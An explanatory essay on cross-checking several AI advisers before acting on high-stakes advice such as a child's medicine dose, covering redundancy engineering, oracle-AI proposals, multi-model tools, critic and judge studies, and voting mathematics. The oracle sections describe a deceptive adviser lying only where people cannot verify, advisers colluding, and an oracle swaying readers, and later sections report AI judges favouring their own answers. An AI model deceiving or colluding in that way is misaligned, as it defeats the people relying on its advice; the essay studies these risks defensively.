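# Asking several AI systems the same question and resolving their disagreements, as a safeguard for high-stakes advice

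## The proposal to ask more than one machine

A person can guard against bad advice from an AI system by asking several systems the same question, comparing their answers, and investigating any disagreement before acting. This suits someone who must act on the advice but can't easily test it, such as a parent measuring out medicine or an engineer relying on a calculation too long to repeat by hand.

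Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones, so the wording is little help in judging whether an answer is correct. A second system's answer at least gives the reader something to compare with the first.

An *adviser* is an AI system that a person asks for an answer or recommendation to act on. A *panel* is two or more advisers that receive the same question. A *cross-check* uses one adviser's answer or judgement to test another's. The aim is to stop an *unacceptable output*, meaning an answer that would do serious harm if someone acted on it, whether it comes from honest error, tampering or deception.

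Asking several AI systems the same question is like getting a second medical opinion. It has the same weakness, because two doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook will agree on its errors.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Pose the same question to several advisers.
2. Keep the advisers apart, so that none sees another's answer or can communicate with it. This is *isolation*.
3. Compare the answers.
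4. If they conflict, settle the conflict, or *escalate*: pass the question to a human expert or a more reliable test.
5. Act on the result, or decline to act.

In a hypothetical case, a child weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms. A medicine's label allows up to 15 milligrams per kilogram in a single dose, so the limit for this child is 300 milligrams. A parent asks three AI advisers for the limit, in separate sessions and in the same words. Two answer 300 milligrams. The third mistakes the 44 pounds for 44 kilograms and answers 660 milligrams, more than twice the correct amount.

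Keeping the advisers isolated from one another matters here even though none is acting in bad faith. An adviser that saw the other replies first might correct its own mistake, but it might also drop a right answer for a wrong one. The parent would then see three matching figures that carried little more information than one.

Comparing replies is fiddly. If one of the correct replies gives the dose as 12.5 millilitres of a syrup that contains 24 milligrams per millilitre, it agrees with a reply of 300 milligrams, but a program that matched only the text would report a conflict. Missing a real conflict is more dangerous. Two advisers may both reply 300 milligrams, one adding "every six hours" and the other "every four", and a parent who reads only the first number misses the difference between 1,200 and 1,800 milligrams a day.

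The parent has answers of 300, 300 and 660 and needs a way to choose between them. An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns several answers into one answer or none. A majority vote returns 300, which is correct in this case. A stricter rule accepts a figure only when all three advisers give it, so here the panel *abstains*, meaning it returns no answer. The parent can also ring a pharmacist, who will probably spot the confusion of units at once. But the vote will sometimes pick the wrong figure, the pharmacist may be closed, and a child who needs the medicine goes without it until the adults act.

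The procedure can also miss an error entirely. If the parent types "44" without the unit, all three advisers may assume kilograms and reply 660. A mistake that several advisers make on the same question is a *shared error*. When it leads them to accept the same false claim, the result is *false agreement*, which comparing the answers does not reveal. The protection a panel gives depends largely on how rare false agreement is.

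### Three reasons for asking again

People turn to a second system for different reasons, and a system that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Sometimes the person who has to use an answer can't understand it. Suppose an adviser recommends half the dose on the label and supports this with a page of reasoning about how the child's kidneys clear the drug. The parent needs a system that can restate that page in terms a layman can follow. This explainer has to see the first adviser's work, so the two can't be kept isolated. It doesn't need to be better at pharmacology or arrive at its own dose, but it must not change what the page says, because a clear explanation of a wrong dose leaves the dose wrong and makes the parent more confident in it.

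If the worry is that the first answer is mistaken, the parent needs a separate answer, preferably one that a second system gives before it receives the first. The second system has to be competent at the question and make its mistakes on different questions from the first system. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so even a second run of the same model can expose a slip that chance produced in the first run. But an error the model learned in training is likely to recur in every run.

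Protecting against deception requires still more of the second system. In this case the adviser has worked out the right dose but gives a different one, perhaps because someone has tampered with it or because training left it with aims its makers did not intend. Competence in the second system is necessary but not enough, since that system might detect the lie and keep quiet. The parent needs a second system with no motive to support the first and no means of coordinating with it. The danger is *collusion*, in which advisers support one another's deceptive answers, with or without communicating. A copy of the first adviser might do well as an explainer and passably as a check on random slips, but it is the worst choice here because it presumably shares whatever aim produced the lie.

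The parent who reads "660 milligrams" cannot tell from the figure which of these problems caused it. This is one reason two lines of work that started from very different questions, about machines that break and machines that might lie, arrived at much the same arrangement.

### From spare hardware to untrusted oracles

Engineers were combining the outputs of several machines by majority vote long before AI advisers existed. In triple modular redundancy, which satellites often use, three units perform the same process and a voting system passes on the majority result, so if one unit fails, the other two mask the fault. The method works because components tend to break at different times. Software does not fail this way. Three copies of one program contain the same bug, so an input that triggers it produces the same wrong output from all three, and the voting system passes that output on.

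N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977, was an attempt to get round this. The University of Washington's course notes *N-version programming* describe it as hardware replication applied to software. N independent teams each write a version of the program, and the versions run simultaneously and vote at specified points. All the teams work from one specification, which must state in advance where the comparisons take place and by what algorithm. A panel that answers in free prose has no such agreement, hence the trouble with millilitres. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, listed diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules isolating the teams from one another, all meant to make their work as independent as possible. The founders called it a conjecture that independent work would make identical faults much rarer, and a well-known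 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s produced evidence against it.

Nobody in this tradition suspected the programs of deception. The idea of guarding against deception as well as failure goes back to about 1990, if Eric Drexler's memory is right. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around that time to publish it. Drexler proposes that people can get trustworthy answers to questions about AI safety by engineering checks and balances among diverse, untrustworthy systems that robustly fail to cooperate with one another. The version he published in a 2019 technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, goes beyond asking every system the same question. Some systems propose answers and others criticise them, and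 any one critic might be enough to break up a collusive scheme.

By then a version of the panel was already in print. In the early 2010s several researchers at Oxford were studying the *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes the first three steps of the procedure almost exactly: ask several slightly different oracles the same question, prevent them from communicating, and see whether they agree, since a lie would work only if they all told the same one. The paper classes this method under "checks and balances", which it calls "probably too uncertain to rely on", and treats shaping the oracle's goals as the most promising approach.

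The same paper has a simpler suggestion, which is to test some of the answers. People would ask only questions that they could solve themselves given enough time, then pick, say, a thousand of the replies at random and check them exhaustively. The picking has to come after the oracle has replied, because an oracle that can work out which questions are tests may answer those differently. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, identified the limit of such spot checks. A dissembling oracle can tell the truth wherever it expects people to be able to verify the answer, and lie where it expects that they cannot. Advice that nobody can verify is exactly the case for which a person would want a panel. (Where checking is cheap the panel is unnecessary. A mathematical proof may take genius to find, but a mechanical procedure can confirm it, so even a thoroughly distrusted oracle could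 safely supply one.)

Bostrom proposed guarding against manipulative answers by building several oracles, each with slightly different code and a slightly different store of information. A simple mechanism would compare their answers and show them to a human only if they all agreed. He also proposed cutting communication between the oracles and trying to hide details of each one's construction from the others. He presented this as a slight mitigation and wrote that consensus *might* be a sign of a true answer.

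Unlike the engineers' vote, Bostrom's rule can return no answer at all. A satellite has to keep working, so its voting system passes on the majority result and discards the odd one out. Bostrom's rule also keeps conflicting answers from the reader, which fits a worry he raises in the same chapter that a sufficiently clever oracle could sway people through the text of its answers, so they should read as little of it as they can.

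### Tools that query several models

Tools that send one query to several companies' models reached ordinary users in 2025 and 2026. Their makers write about blind spots and accuracy but rarely mention deception. Most of these tools show users the models' disagreements, which Bostrom would have suppressed.

LLM Council is a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted online in 2025. It sends a query to several models, asks them to review and rank each other's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response, according to his description, which is reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council*. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing...* lists the default members as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and reports that they write their first answers in parallel. The models therefore work independently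 only in the first round, and whether a dissenting view reaches the final response depends on what a single model, the chairman, writes.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft post of March 30, describes two arrangements in Researcher, the research assistant in the company's Copilot office software. In the one called Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model work on the question at the same time and each writes a complete report. A separate judge model then summarises where the two agree, where they diverge in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what each contributes that the other lacks. Microsoft's user instructions, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, add that both reports stay available in full and that the reader may choose one or combine them. Two models cannot produce a majority, so the reader has to resolve any conflict.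 A reader who stops at the summary, though, relies on the judge model to have identified the conflict.

The other arrangement, Critique, uses a reviewer instead of a panel. GPT drafts a report, Claude checks its sources, completeness and citations, and the reader receives one revised text. Microsoft has published results for Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that a model grades against rubrics. According to gauravanand's post, Critique scored 2.58 points higher than the single-model Researcher for factual accuracy and 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth. The grader was GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company as the drafting model. The post has no comparable figures for Council, and higher grades would not show how often a difference between two reports marks a real error.

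Mozilla.ai's tool for programmers, which its developer describes in *The Star Chamber* (2026), does the most to organise disagreement. It sends a piece of code to Claude, GPT and Gemini, or to other models the user has chosen, without showing any of them the others' comments. It then sorts the reported problems by whether every model, two or more, or only one raised them. Each model reports the location, category and severity of a problem in a fixed form, so the tool can match reports by location and category instead of having to infer whether two differently worded complaints mean the same thing. The tool doesn't block any code, and the programmer who asked for the review decides what to fix.

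Early on, the tool's creator ran it on its own code, in a mode that lets the models debate over several rounds. All three models agreed on three problems, each of medium severity. Two of the three models raised two more, and one of these, a risk that the program might load malicious software packages, was rated high. The creator considered all five genuine. If the tool had followed Bostrom's rule and shown only what every model agreed on, it would have hidden the high-severity problem. This is one developer's account of one run, and it gives no error rate for the sorting. Still, a list of possible faults can include an objection that not every model shares, which adds a few minutes' reading, whereas the parent measuring out medicine has to settle on one dose or give none.

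## Using a second system to explain or check an answer a person cannot follow

Comparing answers only helps if the reader can follow them, and often the reader can't. An answer may rely on terms the reader doesn't know, run to thirty pages, or be so vague that two people would act on it differently. A parent who has a page about how a child's kidneys clear a drug could ask a second system to explain the page or check whether it is right.

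In an early, related proposal, *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) suggested that a "chain" of gradually lesser intelligences, from a superintelligent machine down to people, should help check that machine's trustworthiness at each step. According to LessWrong's *AGI chaining*, people would be able to understand and trust the first machine, which would vouch for the next, and so on upwards.

The forum comment *How might things change if we had an automatic, detailed rationale* proposes an independent "auditor" that summarises an oracle's reasoning and answers questions about it at any level of detail, which is closer to an interpreter than to the guarantor Armstrong wanted. The oracle must not control the auditor, which might work from log files in which the oracle recorded all its reasoning. People who consult AI advisers today rarely have such logs, so the second system usually has to work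 from the text of the answer. It can do so in four ways, which differ mainly in what the second system is shown.

| Procedure | What the second system receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The first answer, usually with the question | The same content in plain terms |
| Fresh answer | The question alone | An answer of its own |
| Criticism | The question and the first answer | A list of faults |
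| Questioning | A claim from the first answer, then the first system's replies | Questions, then a verdict on the claim |

Asking for a fresh answer is the only option that doesn't show the second system the first one's answer. The parent can compare the two figures without knowing any pharmacology, though the page about kidneys will be no easier to understand. If the figures differ, the cause may be the question itself, perhaps because it left out a unit, and the parent can reword it and ask again.

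### Restatement

Restatement can hide an ambiguity, although it looks like the least risky of the four because it asks the second system for no opinion of its own. Prose often has more than one meaning, and a plain version tends to pick one. For example, the line "1,200 milligrams, days 1 to 4" in the first answer could mean 1,200 milligrams on each of the four days or 1,200 milligrams spread over all four, a fourfold difference. If the second system guesses and writes "give 1,200 milligrams every day for four days", the parent sees a clear instruction and has no reason to ask about the ambiguity in the original.

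The second system may also make the same mistake as the first, such as mistaking pounds for kilograms, and then its explanation will give the parent no reason to stop.

Models have misinterpreted even texts that have one exact meaning. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a test on database queries, where a summary can be marked right or wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, correctly summarised 47 of 90 queries in one sentence. It was better at finding faults, detecting the problem in 64 of 75 defective queries, but it also flagged 5 of 15 sound ones. Of the other models that tried those 15, the worst flagged seven and two flagged none. Newer models presumably summarise better, but a parent cannot tell a good summary from a bad one by reading it.

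It helps to ask the second system to quote the passage that supports each sentence of its summary and to list every reading the wording allows. This addresses the second system's guessing about what the answer means, but it doesn't help when both systems make the same mistake.

### Critics and their false alarms

A critic receives the question and the answer and looks for faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for this job. The resulting model, CriticGPT, writes comments and attaches each one to a quoted passage of the answer. To be sure which faults were there, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one.

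CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. Some model-written critiques described bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques were more likely to do so. People who edited the model's critique caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

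More recent experiments have tested whether the critic should be a different model from the author. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. It collected 900 reviews of them from Claude itself and from OpenAI and Google models. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64.

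This result may show only that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not that using a different model helps. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair, and chance could explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap lightweight model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Even the best of these pairs missed more than four in ten errors, so a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

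Only about three in ten of the reviewers' complaints matched a planted error. An automatic matcher counted the rest as false, though some probably identified real faults that nobody had planted. Others plainly came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the 1,995 unmatched complaints from the OpenAI and Google models were that a feature or tool Claude had mentioned did not exist. The same could presumably happen with a medicine approved after the reviewer's training ended.

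Scientific peer review tests whether a reviewer can find faults in long, technical material when nobody has planted them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and well evidenced, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised did not appear in the human reviews.

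But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread over several files, or treated a minor issue as a serious one. The benefits outweigh these errors for a specialist who can discard the bad criticisms, but a layperson who can't might refuse sound advice because of an objection that any pharmacist would dismiss.

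AI reviewers can invent quite specific flaws. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), they received only the text of papers, yet in rare cases they confidently criticized the figures. Nothing in the wording of these comments shows that they are invented.

One response is to have another model check the critic. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AI conference AAAI in which a second model, o4-mini, looked for problems in reviews that an AI system had written. It was not given the papers or told that an AI had written the reviews. Without the paper, a model can notice that a review contradicts itself, but it can't tell whether the paper really has the flaw the review describes.

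People are not a dependable last check either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts examined an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model to cross-examine another, much as a lawyer exposes a false statement by asking the witness about related facts. The examiner writes questions about a claim, and the model that made the claim answers them. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, then declares the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the other model names Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim.

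The method caught between 76% and 84% of false claims on four sets of factual questions when ChatGPT filled both roles and a majority vote over repeated examinations decided the verdict. Between 82% and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of false claims.

Those figures make the method look better than it is, because ChatGPT was wrong so often. On the hardest set, 54% of its claims were false, and the published results imply that the examiner also rejected about 15% of the true ones. With a more accurate adviser, a larger share of the rejections would be mistaken. If the same examiner checked 1,000 claims, of which only 50 were false, it would catch 42 of them but also reject about 140 of the 950 true claims, so fewer than one in four of its rejections would be correct.

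Follow-up questions did worse in a recent test on the same 30 texts, each with five planted errors. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review each text. In a single reading, it found an average of 2.64 planted errors and made 5.23 complaints that matched none of them. Song then let the reviewer question a separate session, which stood in for the author, and review the text again. This time it found 3.03 errors but made 8.47 unmatched complaints.

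Song's explanation is that a reviewer under pressure to report something new makes things up once it has found the easy errors. In a pilot, reviewers also began criticising the replies to their questions instead of the text. But Song's reviewer was asked to list any faults it could find, whereas the examiner in Cohen and colleagues' experiment judged a single claim. A parent would probably do better to have the second system test the claim that the limit is 660 milligrams than to ask what else is wrong with the page.

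Cross-examination works when a false claim contradicts other things the same model will say. It does not catch a mistake or a lie that the model maintains consistently.

### When checking is easier than answering

Using a second system as a critic or examiner makes most sense if finding a flaw is easier than producing a sound answer. A Sudoku, for example, can take a long search to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by seeing whether each row, column and box contains every digit once.

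There is usually no such shortcut for a question of fact. A system can judge from memory whether 15 milligrams per kilogram is the right limit only if it has learned the limit, in which case it could have answered the question itself. A dosing question contains both kinds of problem. Converting 44 pounds to 20 kilograms is easy to verify, but the checker has to recall the limit or look it up.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested models as checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker helps with a quantity they call verifier gain:

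verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions that draw on factual or specialist knowledge.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol gave GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, a maths problem and then pressed it to accept a wrong solution. After that, 62 of its 100 final answers were wrong. Checkers running the same model saw only the problem and the final answer. They approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones.

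A single check would therefore pass about 28 of the 38 right answers and 13 of the 62 wrong ones. Of the 41 answers that pass, 68% would be right, compared with 38% before the check. That is a large improvement from a mediocre checker, though on a single, favourable problem. Nearly a third of the approved answers would still be wrong, and the check would also reject about ten right answers.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

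A person who has two conflicting answers and can follow neither may ask one of the two systems which is better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied what happens then, using 620 real clinical questions from American doctors. Eight current models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

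rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias is three places. Measuring bias this way avoids penalising a model for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also tended to rank them first.

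All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by 2.94. Labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it reduced the bias by only 0.09 of a place. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet known which judges were more accurate.

A model can choose its own wrong answer without favoring it for being its own. A model that reads the child's weight as 44 kilograms will answer 660 milligrams, and when it later has to choose between 660 and 300, it will pick 660 because of the same reading. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the reported self-preference comes from judges' difficulty with hard questions. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced it with another model's equally poor answer to the same question,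 and asked the judge again.

The judges often voted for that answer too. This accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that four earlier studies measured, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

Some favouritism does seem to remain. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges marking programming tasks favoured outputs more strongly when they had identified them as their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that function similarly to themselves.

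For someone choosing a checker, the cause matters less than the pattern Lu and colleagues found across 37 models. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or from a related model by the same developer. Among other models, checkers accepted more wrong answers from those whose solutions were more like their own. This fits Roytburg and colleagues' result, because a model checking its own wrong answers is working on questions it gets wrong, and a model from another developer will be able to answer some of those correctly.

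### Getting the fresh answer first

A practical way to address most of these problems is to get the second system's own answer before showing it the first system's. The parent sends the original question, with units, to a system from a different developer and saves the reply. The parent then pastes in the page about kidneys and asks the second system to explain it in plain terms, say where it differs from the saved answer, and quote the passage that causes the difference. If the second system changes its answer, the parent still has the earlier figure and can ask what prompted the change.

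This order keeps the second system isolated until it has answered. None of the experiments above tested this order directly, and the nearest evidence is weak. In Song's data, Claude did slightly better when it reviewed its work in a fresh session than in the conversation that had produced the work, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Showing reviewers only the finished text, without the original request, also made little difference. It raised the Google models' combined score for errors found and false alarms avoided by two or three points, but did not raise GPT-5.4's.

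The fresh answer also changes what the parent needs from the explanation. If the second system has already answered 300 milligrams, the parent only has to understand the step on the page that produced 660, which is a conversion from pounds that anyone can check. If the second system also answers 660, the parent has no such step to look for and has to decide how much weight to give two matching figures.

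## What agreement and disagreement prove

If a question has one right answer and two advisers answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because both can give the same wrong answer. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to evaluate AI judges without an answer key.

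Suppose two advisers take a test of ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. On each of those four, exactly one of them is wrong, so at least one adviser has made two or more mistakes. A person can work this out without knowing the correct answers. If the advisers had agreed on all ten questions, their shared score could have been anything from zero to ten.

Agreement among AI systems is evidence for their answer only to someone who knows how often each system is wrong and how often they are wrong on the same questions.

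### How often two advisers are wrong together

The two advisers have error rates p₁ and p₂. Their *error correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly an error by one predicts an error by the other on the same question. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

To find how often both are wrong, score an adviser 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on each question it gets right. The average score is then the error rate p, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The product of the two advisers' scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so the average product is the rate at which both are wrong. A correlation is the average product minus the product of the averages, divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging that definition gives:

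rate both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two advisers with error rates p₁ and p₂ made errors independently, both would be wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ of questions. Any overlap beyond that comes from correlation between their errors. The total overlap can't exceed the smaller error rate, because both advisers are wrong only when the more accurate one is wrong.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula for false agreement between two models that judge the same claims. They count only false claims, so a model's error rate is the share of those claims it accepts. The formula also works for a whole set of yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers to such a question are always the same.

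If two advisers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of questions. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.4, both are wrong on 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 3.1%. This rate cannot exceed 5%, the second adviser's error rate, and it reaches that limit when ρ is about 0.69.

The share of questions both advisers get right is 1 − p₁ − p₂ plus the share both get wrong, which is added back because subtracting both error rates counts it twice. At ρ = 0.4, both are right on 88.1% of questions and both are wrong on 3.1%. They therefore agree on 91.2% of questions, and the agreed answer is wrong in 3.1/91.2 = 3.4% of those cases.

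| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.4 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advisers wrong | 0.5% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Advisers disagree | 14% | 8.8% | 5% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.6% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Share of the better adviser's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 38% | None |

Each adviser's accuracy is the same in all three columns. If their errors are independent, an agreed answer has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for the better adviser's answer alone. If their errors overlap as much as possible, an agreed answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than the better adviser's answer alone, because the weaker adviser shares all of the better adviser's errors but disputes some of its correct answers.

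If errors are independent, the better adviser is wrong in about 32% of disagreements, compared with 5% of all questions. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to look further before acting, though the better adviser is still more likely to be right.

A checker whose errors are less correlated with the first adviser's can still be the worse choice if it is wrong more often, as Gorbett and colleagues point out. Suppose the person replaces the 10% adviser with one that is wrong 30% of the time, but whose errors are half as correlated with the better adviser's (ρ = 0.2). The two advisers are then wrong together on 3.5% of questions, up from 3.1%.

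### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking more than two advisers comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. His theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is right. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

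If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five 83.7%, and a majority of thirteen 93.8%.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Add two advisers to a panel with an odd number of members. Their votes can change the result only if the existing panel has decided by a single vote. If it was wrong by one vote, the newcomers rescue it when both are right. If it was right by one vote, they spoil it when both are wrong. Writing q for 1 − p, and n = 2m + 1 for the size of the old panel, the rescues outnumber the spoilings by:

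gain in accuracy = C(n, m) × (pq)^(m+1) × (p − q)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m advisers from n. The gain is positive whenever p is more than one half. At p = 0.7, going from one adviser to three adds 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, which raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 78.4%. That chance approaches certainty as the panel grows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of right votes settles close to p, which is more than half.

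If p is below one half, the same argument runs backwards and a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), advisers that never communicate aren't necessarily independent, although people often suppose they are. Voters who share evidence, concepts or methods tend to be right or wrong together, even in a secret ballot.

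The encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of the theorem in which some questions are misleading. Suppose each adviser is right 80% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 20% of the time on the tenth, perhaps because that question leaves out a unit. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy therefore approaches 90%, not the near certainty that Condorcet's theorem seems to imply for advisers with an average accuracy of 74%.

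### Why a good panel often looks divided

A person who consults a large panel of advisers can see how they voted but not which answer is right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) worked out how often that person will see a split, with at least two advisers on each side. They kept all of Condorcet's assumptions, including that advisers are independent and better than chance. Even so, a split becomes practically certain as the panel grows. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, the probability of a split approaches certainty faster than the probability of a correct majority.

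The 80% comes from comparing how quickly two chances shrink as the number of advisers, K, increases.

A panel avoids a split only if all its members agree or all but one do. In a large panel, this nearly always means that all or all but one are right. If each of K advisers is independently right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance that all are right is p^K, and the chance that exactly one is wrong is K × q × p^(K−1). Apart from the slowly growing factor K, each extra adviser multiplies both chances by p.

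When most of a large panel is wrong, the vote is most likely split almost evenly. Any particular arrangement of half right and half wrong votes has probability (pq)^(K/2), and there are roughly 2^K such arrangements. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore roughly (2√(pq))^K, so each extra adviser multiplies it by 2√(pq).

Near-unanimity disappears faster than wrong majorities if p < 2√(pq). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p < 4q, or p < 0.8.

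The exact chance of a split in a panel of four or more is:

chance of a split = 1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p)

When each adviser is right 70% of the time, the smallest panel in which a split is at least as likely as a correct majority has 14 advisers. That panel splits 95.3% of the time and has a correct majority 93.8% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. At 60% accuracy, the smallest such panel has six advisers. At 80% accuracy or above, a split is always less likely than a correct majority, but splits are still common. For example, a panel of 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time splits on about 61% of questions, and its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

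When the panel of 14 splits, the majority is right in 93.4% of cases, almost the same as its accuracy over all cases. A split alone is therefore not a sign that something has gone wrong, and this matters more than the crossover at 80%.

The margin of the vote matters much more. Suppose both options were equally likely beforehand, and the majority leads by d votes. For each pair of advisers that vote on opposite sides, the evidence cancels out, which leaves:

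chance that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

If each adviser is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time. Two advisers who agree are equally reliable, because the margin is also two. A 2–1 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A 12–2 vote is also split, but its majority is right about 99.98% of the time.

Calculating these figures requires the advisers' accuracy on the question at hand, which can differ from their average benchmark score. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a panel of 14 advisers who are 51% accurate on hard questions and 89% accurate on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. Average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority is right only 76.5% of the time. Splits occur 73.2% of the time, so they are now less common than correct majorities.

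### The effective number of votes

When advisers' errors are correlated, each extra adviser adds less information than an independent one would. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent advisers that would provide as much information as the correlated panel.

To derive it, suppose all k advisers have the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Score errors 1 and right answers 0 as before, and call the variance of one adviser's score v. The variance of the total is kv from the individual advisers plus k(k − 1)ρv from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average score, v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average score of n independent advisers has variance v/n. The two are equal when:

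effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, to panels of AI judges. At ρ = 0.4, three advisers are worth 1.7 votes and nine are worth 2.1, close to what Kohli measured for nine real models. Adding more advisers can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 votes here.

The effective number of votes is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to how often a majority will be right. Sasahara and colleagues describe three advisers that are all right on 50% of questions and all wrong on 20%. On the other 30%, two are right and one is wrong. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and ρ is about 0.52, so the panel has only about 1.5 effective votes. Yet its majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers with the same individual accuracy.

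This panel's unanimous answers are dangerous to rely on. The three advisers agree on 70% of all questions and give the same wrong answer on 20% of all questions, so 29% of their unanimous answers are wrong. With independent advisers of the same accuracy, the figure would be 7%. A person who always follows the majority does slightly better with the correlated panel than with an independent one, but a person who acts only on unanimous answers does much worse.

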